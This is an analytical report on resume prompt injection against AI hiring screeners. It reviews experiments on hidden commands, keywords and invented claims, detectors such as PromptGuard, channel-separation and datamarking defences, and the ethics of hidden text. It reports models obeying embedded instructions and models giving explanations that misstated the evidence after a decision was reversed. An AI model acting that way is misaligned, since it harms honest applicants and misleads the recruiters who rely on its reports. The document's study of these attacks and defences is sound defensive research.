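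With the directive, DeepSeek typically ranked a candidate with half the experience first or second, ahead of at least four of the five people with ten years. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, but their own figures show that this happened much more often on DeepSeek. If the five weaker candidates started in the bottom five places, their average position was 8th, and a gain of 6.5 places moves that average to 1.5. If they started any higher, they finished higher still. On GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives an average finish of about 5.4, roughly the middle of the list.

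According to the paper's text, stronger candidates also keep higher success rates. This is true for praise on DeepSeek but not for the directive, with which weaker candidates succeeded more often (93.2% against 79.0%). One of the five stronger candidates was usually first already, so their success rate could hardly go above 80%, and the lower figure doesn't mean the directive worked badly for them.

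"Weaker" here means less experienced. Every candidate had at least the five years of experience the advertisement asked for, so an employer who interviewed the wrong one would still have seen someone qualified. The experiment can't show whether a directive would help someone who clearly couldn't do the job.

### Why the advantage disappears when most applicants inject

Baxi and colleagues then added the text to multiple resumes, running 30 rounds for each combination because there were so many combinations. On DeepSeek, the gain fell steadily as more resumes contained the text, and the success rate approached zero once about 80% of them did. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with the directive, but praise had given little advantage on that model to begin with.

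Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that *k* out of *N* equal candidates inject, and that the model puts all of them ahead of everybody else. The injectors then share the top *k* places, where the average position is (*k* + 1)/2. They started with an average position of (*N* + 1)/2, so

average gain = (*N* + 1)/2 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (*N* − *k*)/2

With ten candidates and one injector, the gain is 4.5 places, slightly more than the gain observed with DeepSeek. With five injectors it falls to 2.5 places, and with ten it is zero because every candidate has the same advantage.

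With eight injectors, however, the formula still gives an average gain of one place, while the observed success rate was already near zero. Crowding is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The model may also have stopped treating the text as a sign of quality once it appeared on nearly every resume.

The formula also shows that honest candidates lose the places that injectors gain. If eight injectors rise by one place each, the two honest candidates fall by four places each. Baxi and colleagues did not measure this loss, but it follows from the fixed number of places. Widespread injection could therefore barely help the people who use it and still do real harm to the few who don't.

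Saturation currently gives employers little protection. About 1% of real resumes contain hidden text, so a typical pool of a hundred applicants would contain one such resume, and Baxi and colleagues found the largest effect when only one resume in the pool had hidden text.

### Verdicts on real profiles

Many screeners judge each candidate separately, and *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* tested that arrangement with more realistic material. Its researchers collected 1,000 job postings and 1,000 professional profiles from LinkedIn, covering 14 fields from technology to education. They used a text-matching program to find up to five plausible jobs for each person, dropped the poor fits, and drew 150 job-candidate pairs at random from the rest. A model then labeled each pair a strong match, a potential match or not a match.

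The researchers altered each profile in four ways, inserting instructions to the model, keywords from the job posting, invented work experience, or false statements about the job itself. An attack succeeded if the verdict rose by at least one level. The researchers tested nine models, three of them at two reasoning settings, which control how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The last column of the table shows the average of the study's success rates for the four kinds of text.

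| Model and setting | Instructions | Keywords | Average of all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 95% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.9% | 18.5% | 35% |
| GPT OSS 120B, low reasoning | 16.2% | 8.5% | 30% |
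| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 29% |
| GPT OSS 120B, high reasoning | 11.9% | 7.3% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 21% |

The averages overstate how vulnerable most models were to an ordinary hidden instruction, because the false statements about the job raised verdicts much more often than the instructions did on nearly every model. An ordinary instruction succeeded between 8% and 39% of the time on every model except the two GPT-5 models at minimal reasoning. Keywords, the study's closest match to the skill lists that make up most hidden text in real resumes, succeeded less than 23% of the time, with the same two exceptions.

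The largest difference in the table is between two settings of GPT-5 mini. Hidden instructions succeeded in about 95% of tests at minimal reasoning and about 20% at high. Reasoning helped Qwen3 less, cutting its average from 46% to 35%, and made almost no difference to GPT OSS, so an employer can't assume that a higher setting will solve the problem. The paper describes the high setting of GPT-5 mini as using "advanced prompting techniques" and the minimal one as using basic prompting, although it says elsewhere that all the models shared one prompt. If the prompts differed, they may explain some of the gap between the two settings.

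The researchers suggest that the GPT-5 models did badly because OpenAI's safety training focuses on whether the output is harmful. Calling somebody a strong match isn't harmful on its face, so the training wouldn't discourage it. This is a reasonable idea about resumes in general, but it doesn't explain the results in the table. GPT-5 mini has the same training at both reasoning settings, yet at high reasoning it was among the most resistant models tested.

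It is also strange that keywords worked 94% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 82% on GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, when they worked less than a quarter of the time on everything else. The two models may have been unusually sensitive to keywords. Or their verdicts on the unaltered profiles may have been so low or unstable that almost any change would have raised them.

### What counts as a wrong verdict

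These success rates compare a model's verdict with its own earlier verdict, not with a correct answer, which the study found hard to establish.

It measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *Pₑ* is the rate expected by chance,

κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The researchers compared the verdicts of three models (the DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 without reasoning) on 463 unaltered pairs. Kappa was 0.079, and all three agreed on only 21% of the pairs. The DeepSeek model called 80% of the candidates at least a potential match, while Gemini did so for 20%. For the average applicant, then, it would matter more which of these two models the employer had bought than whether anyone had tampered with the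 resume.

People did only slightly better. Three raters with experience hiring for software or machine-learning jobs judged 61 pairs, and their kappa was 0.122. They may have disagreed in part because they had no stated experience hiring in most of the other fields the postings covered, but choosing among applicants is also partly a matter of opinion.

Because of this disagreement, a model that changes its verdict on a borderline candidate may be correcting a mistake, but the study would still count the change as a successful attack. Models also vary from one run to the next at their default settings, so some verdicts would rise if the researchers submitted the same profile twice. The success rates don't subtract these accidental rises, which could account for a good part of the lowest figures in the table, the 7% to 9% for keywords.

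Success rates for different models aren't strictly comparable either, because candidates already rated a strong match, the top verdict, cannot rise but still count in the total. The DeepSeek model gave 34% of candidates the top verdict from the start, so its success rate could not go much above 66%. Gemini gave that verdict to only about 1%, so nearly all of its candidates could rise. DeepSeek was therefore more vulnerable, relative to Gemini, than the table suggests.

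To find clearly wrong upgrades, the researchers looked at the candidates whom all three raters had rejected. The models accepted 5.3% of these candidates as a potential or strong match without an attack and 42.2% under attack, an increase of about 37 points. The 42.2% figure is the study's most worrying, because none of the raters thought these candidates were suitable.

But there were only 19 such candidates. Testing them with many models and attacks produces more verdicts but doesn't add candidates, and another 19 might have given quite a different result. The figure also averages over everything in the table above, including the GPT-5 models at minimal reasoning and the false statements about the job, so it doesn't describe any particular screener. The 5.3% looks doubtful too, because it is exactly one in 19, yet the study presents it as an average over models, one of which accepted 80%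 of candidates in general. If it came from a single strict model, the increase caused by the attacks would be overstated.

The direction of the effect still holds. Added text raised verdicts for candidates whom experienced people had unanimously rejected, and in the ranking experiment it put less experienced candidates above more experienced ones. How often this happens depends on the model and the prompt.

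### Do newer models resist?

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and three of the others have only 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics card. The strongest public models are now several generations ahead, including the one described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The older results still matter because a company with thousands of resumes to score has good reason to use a cheap model, and an applicant can't tell which model it has chosen. The vulnerable models also included GPT-5, which was OpenAI's flagship when it came out in August 2025.

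Developers now publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, the kind a resume would carry, in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections have been harder to stop than direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect injections but only about 0.05% of direct attacks.

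An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its attack competitions. Astra gave way at least once within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, against 27.0% for Sol. A job applicant normally gets one attempt at each employer, with no chance to see the result and try again. The rate for a single attempt must be below 8.5%, and if the 15 attempts were independent it was at least about 0.6%, since

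1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁵ ≈ 0.085

A hidden instruction that is unlikely to work for any one applicant can still be a problem for the employer. If 15 applicants each try it once, the screener has 15 chances to fail, and at least one applicant may get through.

Anthropic's models have improved too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The surrounding software can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat found that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent (a program that uses websites on a person's behalf), attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. A resume screener built on the same model might not have those safeguards.

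It is hard to know how far these results apply to hiring. Gray Swan tests whether hidden text can make an agent steal data, destroy files or send money. A model can learn to treat such actions as suspect because they are plainly wrong. But raising a candidate from "potential" to "strong" is a legitimate, routine part of screening, so a model that resists those attacks might still follow hidden text that asks for a higher rating. On the other hand, Gray Swan's attackers are skilled and persistent, while most applicants who hide instructions are copying a line from the internet.

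None of these tests has much bearing on hidden qualifications, which contain no command for a model to resist.

### What stands between the model and an interview

Both experiments put the text straight into the model's prompt, without a parser, a filter, kill questions or a recruiter. In Baxi and colleagues' study, the added text wasn't hidden, because the model received plain text rather than a formatted page. The experiments therefore test the case most favourable to the applicant, in which the text has already reached the model intact.

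In a real system, a parser may drop a simple command before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be common, but they had no outcome data to check. They chose not to try attacks on live screening systems because that could have harmed real applicants or interfered with hiring.

The question given to the model probably matters too. Baxi and colleagues asked for one overall ranking, which gave the model broad discretion. Some commercial tools use narrower questions. *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) describes Ashby, a system in which the recruiter defines the criteria for the job, and the model judges each applicant against every criterion and explains its reasoning. A general claim that the candidate is excellent gives such a system little evidence that the person has, for example, negotiated a contract, though a false but specific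 claim might be more effective.

A better score may not change the outcome for an applicant. Barach counts an attack as successful only if it changed the outcome of the screening, which is a stricter test than Baxi and colleagues use, since they count a rise of a single place. Somebody who moves from 300th to 200th on a list of 500 will still not hear back. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, gives the example of a job with 500 applicants, 50 of them good, where the employer won't interview even all of those 50. The applicants with most to gain are those just below the cut-off, in a group of similar people. Their situation is similar to Baxi and colleagues' first test, where candidates were equal and the effect on DeepSeek was nearly as large as it could be.

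### Applicants' stories and recruiters' denials

The only evidence from real hiring is people's own accounts. Rumage repeats the account of a recent graduate who told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications before she hid a prompt in her resume, and six from 30 afterwards. A Reddit user reported getting three interviews after three months without a reply.

The graduate's results are stronger evidence than most anecdotes, but luck could still explain them. If the hidden text made no difference and all 90 applications were equally likely to lead to an interview, the probability that at least six of the seven interviews would come from the last 30 is about 0.5%. That would make luck a poor explanation if she had been picked in advance, but she wasn't. If several hundred people tried the same thing and it did nothing, one or two of them would see a result like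 hers by chance, and they are the ones who would tell a reporter. She may also have changed other things between the first 60 applications and the last 30, such as the kind of job she applied for or the rest of her resume.

Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, mentions people who say that hidden instructions made recruiting bots write to them in capital-letter poetry or send them a recipe for flan. These results are harder to attribute to luck than an interview, which an applicant might have got anyway. If the stories are true, some automated recruiting tools do follow instructions planted in a person's profile. However, these tools seem to be ones that send messages to possible candidates, and they do not necessarily decide who gets an interview.

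Recruiters mostly say the trick fails. Peditto told Dodds, "I can't think of one legitimate ATS system that this would work on," and told Rumage that very few companies simply give a resume to ChatGPT and ask whether the candidate is any good. Max Leaming of ManpowerGroup said its software extracts only the parts of a resume it classes as important and is very good at finding hidden text. Peditto added that a person will read the resume anyway, often in a version that shows all the text, and does not have to follow the software's recommendation.

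Employers and vendors have an interest in making these denials, since they would rather applicants believed the trick is hopeless. Recruiters also have a blind spot that mirrors the applicants'. They remember the attempts they caught, but a successful injection that nobody noticed would look to them like a good candidate near the top of the list. Peditto's point about the human reader applies only to resumes that somebody opens. If a recruiter reads the first 30 of 500, an applicant gains from a false promotion into the 30, and no human considers the honest applicant who dropped to 31st.

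The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Both allow that badly built screeners can be fooled, or could be until recently, but they differ over how many employers still use one. Dodds reports Leaming's view that the odds of success were "okay" two years earlier and have since become very slim. Peditto accepts that such techniques often work on unsophisticated scanning systems but believes, without offering a count, that most employers have modern ones. Julia Toothacre, a career strategist at ResumeBuilder.com, says that a prompt can work depending on how complex the system is, though many recruiters tell her that they rely more on knockout questions, which hidden text can't affect. Daniel Chait, the chief executive of Greenhouse, says that companies risk falling victim if their tools are not correctly programmed.

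## How can employers find hidden text or stop it from working?

An employer can search resumes for hidden text or build the screener so that hidden text makes no difference. The evidence for searching is better, because researchers have tried it on tens of thousands of real resumes. They have tested the other approach only on resumes they wrote or altered themselves, and a protection that works on one model can fail on another.

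### Two detectors built for resumes

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for their study of hireEZ's resumes, and hireEZ now runs both. The Hybrid Cascade Detector, which produced the study's main count, first uses a set of rules to check how each piece of text would look on the page. The rules flag text that is too small to read, too close in colour to its background, or almost invisible because it is so faint. About 98% of resumes contain no such text and pass immediately. For the rest, the detector sends only the flagged passages to a language model, which judges whether each one looks like an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident.

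The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer makes an image of every page, as a recruiter would see it, and separately extracts all the text in the file. A model that can read both images and text then looks for words that appear only in the extracted text and judges whether somebody hid them on purpose. The detector doesn't need a rule for each way of hiding text because it compares only the page images and the extracted text.

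Both detectors identify the passage that caused the flag, so a person can check it. The researchers compared them on 62,029 resumes, using GPT-5 in both, then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

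Precision is the share of flagged resumes that really contain manipulation. The cascade detector flagged 793 resumes and the comparison detector 602, so

cascade precision = (517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) ÷ 793 ≈ 86.1%

comparison precision = (517 × 1.00 + 41) ÷ 602 ≈ 92.7%

The samples don't justify the decimal places. If the reviewers had drawn a different hundred from the 276, they might easily have confirmed 50 or 69, which would put the cascade detector's precision between about 83% and 89%.

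Recall, the share of manipulated resumes that a detector flags, is harder to establish, because somebody would have to read the 61,151 resumes that both detectors passed. The table does set a ceiling. It implies about 724 manipulated resumes that at least one detector found, of which the cascade detector found 94% and the comparison detector 77%. The true figures are lower if both detectors missed the same resumes. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate catches, and the same method applied here gives

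683 × 558 ÷ 517 ≈ 737

or about 13 resumes that both detectors missed. But the method assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, since text that is hard for one to spot may well be hard for the other, so 13 is likely to be too low.

The comparison also left out about a quarter of the dataset, mostly because the comparison detector timed out. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to unusually long resumes, such as those over 20 pages, although it seems unlikely that a quarter of applicants send resumes that long. An employer using this detector needs a plan for the files it can't finish. The researchers suggest comparing one page at a time, which would take more calls to the model but keep each one short.

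A large employer could afford either detector. The cascade detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs about $0.0001 per resume, because it sends so little text to the language model. The comparison detector takes 24.82 seconds and costs $0.0134. Checking all of the nearly 200,000 resumes in the study would cost about $20 and take 75 hours with the cascade detector, compared with $2,680 and 1,380 hours with the comparison detector. Dividing the work among several machines would shorten the wait.

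The two detectors make different kinds of mistake. The cascade detector's false alarms are mostly invisible text that nobody meant as a trick, such as watermark fragments, decorative lettering, and oddly formatted headers and footers. The comparison detector's false alarms are often visible passages that the model wrongly reports as hidden. A recruiter can dismiss these by looking at the page. Leftover template text takes more judgement, because it really is hidden and the recruiter must decide whether anyone intended it.

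### What the flags mean for 100,000 applicants

Suppose that an employer runs the cascade detector on 100,000 resumes and gets the same results as in the comparison. Then

100,000 × 793 ÷ 62,029 ≈ 1,280 flagged

1,280 × 0.861 ≈ 1,100 rightly flagged

1,280 − 1,100 ≈ 180 wrongly flagged

An honest applicant has less than a one in 500 chance of being among the 180 or so flagged by mistake. But about one in seven flagged resumes is flagged wrongly. An employer that automatically rejected every flagged applicant would turn away those 180 people because of something like a watermark.

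The one-in-seven share of mistaken flags depends on how many applicants hide text, as well as on the detector. If half as many did so and the detector treated honest resumes as before, it would correctly flag about 550 resumes and still wrongly flag 180, so a quarter of its flags would be mistakes. The share of resumes flagged at hireEZ has varied over the years, so an employer can't assume that 86% of the software's flags will always be correct.

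Employers can reduce false alarms by using both detectors. Both would flag about 830 of the 1,280 resumes, and the reviewers found no mistakes in a sample of 100 resumes that both had flagged, though a sample of that size could miss an error rate of up to 3%. Running the comparison detector on only the 1,280 flagged resumes would cost about $17, on top of $10 for the first pass. A person could then check the remaining 450 or so that only the cascade detector had flagged, of which 270 would be manipulated and 180 would not. An employer that ignored those 450 would avoid nearly all the false alarms but miss a large share of the real cases.

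Separate work supports comparing the page with the text. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first searches a document for phrases resembling instructions to a reviewer or screener. When it finds one, it makes an image of that part of the page, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and checks whether the phrase is there. Murray ran the tool on the 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly, a false-alarm rate of 0.092%. The OCR software had misread non-English letters in two of them and very small type in the third.

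At that rate, 100,000 documents would produce about 90 false alarms, half as many as the cascade detector's 180. But conference papers have plainer designs than many resumes, and the tool looks for much less than the cascade detector does. It ignores hidden qualifications, the most common kind of hidden text in real resumes. It may also have missed some hidden instructions. It found none in these papers, which Murray chose because the conference's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, although the papers' authors could have removed the prompts before publication.

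Murray also collected 113 real documents with hidden prompts, including 65 CVs, and the tool found the prompt in every one. It correctly passed six documents whose prompts were visible. The test was easier than it sounds because Murray found the documents by searching Google for phrases much like those on the tool's list. The tool averaged 44 seconds per document on a laptop.

### Why general injection detectors fail on resumes

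Several research groups and companies have released general-purpose detectors for prompt injection, and an employer might add one to its screener to save effort. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on text extracted from 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text. Meta's PromptGuard is a classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether a text contains an injection. DataSentinel uses a model trained to be especially sensitive to injected instructions. The numbers of flagged resumes in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

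| Detector | Resumes flagged | Manipulated resumes found, out of 100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | About 12 | 7 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | About 11 | 5 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | Over 9,000 | 87 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel did slightly worse than chance. One resume in a hundred was manipulated, so flagging resumes at random would have given a precision of 1%.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed nearly everything because they look for instructions, and most hidden text in resumes contains none. Once software extracts the text from a resume, a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one, so a better language model wouldn't solve the problem. Instructions made up about a tenth of the hidden text in this dataset, so the seven resumes PromptArmor found could be most of those that contained one.

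Both of the researchers' new detectors had already flagged the 100 manipulated resumes used in the test. The test therefore fairly measures how the general detectors perform on known cases, but it can't measure how much better the new detectors are.

Extracting the text first also makes commands harder to detect. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, such as memos, invoices and course handouts, and put hidden instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard found only 25.2% of the manipulated files in the test set from their extracted text. A detector that combined the text with information about how the file draws it found 971 out of 973. Models that used only the drawing information did much worse, so the wording also helps when it is combined with that information.

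The combined detector wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 clean files, or 4%. That error rate is a bigger problem when attacks are rarer. A third of the files in this dataset contained an attack, but in a pool of 100,000 resumes where 1% do, the detector would produce about 1,000 correct flags and nearly 4,000 wrong ones. The error rate for ordinary resumes might be lower, because Thienpreecha and Subramanian deliberately made half of the clean files resemble the manipulated ones. They don't claim that their detector would work on real documents from other sources.

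Employers should check the original file for hidden text before a parser converts it to plain text, and keep the file afterwards. If a vendor's injection detector runs just before the language model, most of the evidence has already been lost.

### Giving the model only what a person can see

Screening software can ignore hidden text without anyone having to detect it. If the software extracts only the words visible on the rendered page, it drops hidden instructions and hidden lists of skills. It also drops watermarks left over from a template, so applicants who used the template don't come under suspicion. Barach recommends this approach and says it improves correctness as much as security, because the software then judges the same document as the recruiter. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* also recommends it, and advises employers to keep both the original and the cleaned text so that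 someone can later audit the difference.

This is the only one of the methods for resisting hidden text that works as well against hidden qualifications as against hidden commands. Hidden commands are rare, so that is a strong reason to do it first.

One way to keep hidden text out of a screener is to have OCR software read an image of each page. OCR sometimes misreads words, as it did with the non-English letters in Murray's test. A recruiter using OCR in a detector can correct such a mistake by looking at the page, but in a screener it could remove a skill or qualification from the application without anyone noticing. Applicants whose names or former employers have accented letters might be affected more than others. An employer would want to measure these errors on its own applications before relying on OCR. Alternatively, software can follow the file's drawing directions and leave out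 whatever they make invisible. This avoids misreadings but requires the software to interpret the directions correctly.

### Keeping the employer's orders apart from the applicant's text

Some hidden instructions may still reach the model, and some applicants put instructions in plain view. The easiest precaution is to put a warning in the operator's part of the prompt. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, which measured whether added text raised a candidate's verdict, tested a single rule telling the model to reject any candidate who was trying to cheat. The rule cut the success rate of injected instructions from 82.6% to 8.4% on GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, but only from 32.5% to 31.2% on Qwen3 8B without reasoning. Even on GPT-5, the rule did little to stop invented work experience, which still succeeded 85.9% of the time.

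Channel separation goes further by marking where the applicant's text begins and ends. Barach built an open-source system, ResumeShield, that works in four stages. The first three clean the resume by removing text that wouldn't be displayed, normalising unusual characters, and deleting phrases that look like commands. The fourth puts the remaining text between markers, and the operator's instructions state that nothing between the markers is an order.

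Barach tested the system on 104 synthetic resumes, 72 of which contained an injected instruction, and switched the stages on and off to see what each one contributed.

| Protection | Attacks that changed the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting command-like phrases only | 61.1% |
| Removing undisplayed text only | 33.3% |
| All three cleaning stages, no markers | 16.7% |
| Markers only, no cleaning | 0% |
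| All four stages | 0% |

No language model took part in the test that produced these zeros. Barach used a simple program that imitates a screener and follows a fixed rule. It obeys any command it recognises outside the markers and treats everything between them as material to score, so no instruction can succeed once the whole resume is between the markers. Barach acknowledges this and expects the success rate against a production model to be above zero.

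The 100% at the top of the table is just as artificial. Most of the real models in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* followed an ordinary injected instruction less than 40% of the time. Barach argues that the order of the results should still hold in practice, with separation ahead of cleaning, which is plausible, but the simulation can't establish that either. If a real model followed an instruction between the markers 20% of the time, the three cleaning stages would look like the better protection.

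ResumeShield also doesn't yet handle PDF or Word files, the formats in which most resumes arrive. Its detector raised no false alarms, but the test included only 32 clean resumes, and a false-alarm rate as high as 9% could produce that result by chance. The best argument for the markers is that they add only about 55 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and all four stages together take less than half a millisecond per resume. An employer can therefore use them on every application without deciding which applicants to suspect.

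### Real models and the marked resume

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran the kind of test that Barach's work lacked. They gave synthetic resumes to four recent open-weight models, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. The embedded instructions included demands to shortlist the candidate, claims that a manager had authorised an exception, and directions to accept weaker evidence than the job required.

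The researchers presented each resume in five ways:

- as ordinary text, with no protection
- with a warning that the resume is evidence about the candidate and never a source of instructions
- with the warning, and with markers at the start and end of the resume
- with the warning, and with a special character in place of every space, so that each phrase carries a sign of where it came from (datamarking)
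- with the warning, and with the whole resume in an encoded form that the model has to decode

Models followed the embedded instructions about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% of the time with the most effective protection. The 96% must describe only the three models that often complied, because the fourth, GPT-OSS, did not. With the warning alone, no attack on GPT-OSS succeeded, and adding markers or datamarking did not change that. This fits the earlier study, in which GPT-OSS followed fewer injected instructions than most models.

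Datamarking greatly reduced compliance with hidden instructions in MiniMax and DeepSeek, but Nemotron kept complying. With the same resumes, warning and marks, safety depended on the model, which is the opposite of what Barach's simulation assumes. An employer therefore can't rely on a protection just because it worked in somebody else's tests. It has to test the protection on the model it uses, and again when the vendor changes that model.

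Roy and colleagues also examined the explanations that many screeners return with their verdicts, which a recruiter might hope would look suspicious when a verdict had been manipulated. They studied 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision went against what the attacker wanted. The attacks included instructions in resumes and requests typed by staff without the authority to make them. The attacks reversed 93 decisions, and all 93 came with a new fault in the explanation. Of the 2,098 decisions that stayed the same, eight came with a new fault.

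In one example, a model rejected a candidate for lacking a requirement, then shortlisted the same candidate and reported that the requirement was met, even though the evidence in the resume had not changed. A recruiter who read only the explanation would see a normal-looking assessment of a qualified person.

The perfect score of 93 out of 93 is not very surprising, because a model that shortlists a candidate who should be rejected under the rules and the evidence must either misreport the evidence or cite an exception that nobody authorised. A recruiter who compares the stated reasons with the resume therefore has a good chance of catching the reversal. According to Kingery, a person makes all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, but a person who relies on the model's summary without opening the resume adds little protection.

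Baxi and colleagues suggest that employers look more closely at candidates near the cut-off and rely less on free-form self-promotion, but they didn't test either idea. Checking why candidates just above the cut-off were placed there would be a sensible start, though it wouldn't help an honest candidate whom a manipulated resume had pushed just below it.

### What the defences cost honest applicants

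Developers can also train a model to resist hidden instructions. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* took 10,000 examples of ordinary questions and texts, none about hiring, inserted an unrelated instruction into each text, and trained a model to point out the instruction instead of following it. The paper then compared this training with the one-line rule about cheating, and with the two together. The last column of the table shows how often the model accepted candidates with unaltered profiles. The other columns show how often each kind of added text raised a verdict.

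| Defence | Instructions | Keywords | Invented experience | False statements about the job | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 16.3% | 41.1% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 18.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| Training | 16.0% | 12.3% | 24.5% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 9.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

Training helped least against keywords, which contain no instruction for the model to detect. The rule in the prompt appears to work better, halving the success of keywords, but the test probably overstates its effect. The test keywords were labeled as hidden, which the model could use to identify them, while skills extracted from a real PDF have no such label.

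The last column matters most to an employer. With both defences in place, the model accepted 26.8% of honest candidates, down from 46.2%, or about six for every ten it accepted before. Nearly all applicants are honest, so this drop affects many people. In a pool of 100,000 with 1,000 manipulated resumes, a drop of 19.4 percentage points means about 19,000 fewer honest applicants accepted. The same defences cut the average success rate of the attacks by 26.3 points, which would prevent about 260 undeserved promotions, or only about 100 if all the hidden text were keywords.

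These figures make the tradeoff look worse than it has to be. The researchers count the lost acceptances as false rejections, but they had no reliable record of who was qualified, and some of those candidates may have been poor matches that the model had wrongly accepted before. The researchers also recommend that employers lower their threshold to compensate. If a company always interviews its top 30, it doesn't matter that the model is stricter with everyone, but uneven strictness among honest applicants matters a great deal, and acceptance rates alone can't show it. The 46.2% also matches the share of candidates that Qwen3 8B accepted without reasoning elsewhere in the study, so the figures may describe only that small model.

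Greater strictness also explains part of the apparent benefit. A model that accepts fewer applicants overall will upgrade fewer manipulated resumes, even if it is no better at recognising manipulation.

The wording of the rule may be partly to blame for the harm to honest applicants. It told the model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat, so the model had to judge who was cheating and could reject an honest applicant by mistake. The warning that Roy and colleagues used only tells the model to treat the resume as evidence and ignore any orders in it, so an applicant with a suspicious line is still judged on the rest. That might harm honest applicants much less, but Roy and colleagues didn't test how their protections affect ordinary assessments. They name this as the next thing to study. Replacing every space in a resume with a special character may make it harder for a model to read,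 and encoding the resume may make it harder still.

Most employers can't train a model, because they rent one from a vendor or developer. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier research and report that this kind of training can make a model less useful and can still fail against strong attacks. Another common defence, limiting the actions an AI system may take, doesn't apply here because a screener only returns a score.

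### False claims in plain view

None of these methods addresses lies in visible text. If an applicant invents a job and lists it in black type, the page and the extracted text match, so a detector won't flag the lie. Extracting only visible text keeps the claim, and channel separation passes it to the model as evidence, as it should with any claim about work experience.

Vincent Granville's resume, including its mention of Google, would pass all of these checks, and the mention wasn't false. An employer can ask for references or set a test, but a screener that sees only the resume can't do either.

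## Is hidden text cheating, and how should a flagged applicant be treated?

An employer that finds hidden text in a resume still has to decide whether the applicant did anything wrong. People who object to hidden text say it deceives the recruiter, takes places from honest applicants and shows that the applicant can't be trusted. Whether they are right depends on what the text contains. For example, three people might apply for the same data analyst job. Ana hides a command telling the screener to recommend her, Ben hides a list of programming tools he knows how to use, and Carl hides a master's degree he never earned.

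### The case against

Ana's command makes no claim about her, so in a narrow sense it isn't a lie. But the recruiter will take the screener's score as an assessment of her resume, and Ana has tried to make it reflect her command instead. Carl's claim to a degree is a lie, and hiding it makes it worse, because the recruiter who might have phoned the university never sees it. Ben misleads the recruiter much less. The recruiter wrongly believes that the visible page is the whole application, but the screener gives Ben credit only for things he can do. If the hidden text were visible, Ben's resume would look cluttered, while Ana and Carl would have to justify what they wrote.

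An undeserved rise in the ranking pushes other applicants down, which matters most when recruiters stop reading early. SocialTalent's *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary* cites Nathalia Aryani of Terra Vista, who points out that recruiters often review applications in batches and stop once they have enough qualified people. Aryani gives this as a reason to doubt that the trick works. If it does work, Ana and Carl may take a place in the first batch from somebody better qualified. Ben's hidden list might only correct a mistake, if the screener would otherwise have ranked him below people who know less. Even so, it gives him an advantage over applicants who also left skills off their resumes to save space but didn't hide them in the file.

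Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, argues that the intent to manipulate makes a similar practice in academic publishing wrong, whether or not it works. That seems right about Ana, who tried to get an interview by something other than merit, even if a parser dropped her hidden line. But harm to other applicants is a large part of the case for a severe penalty, and a failed attempt does much less harm because it doesn't take anyone's place.

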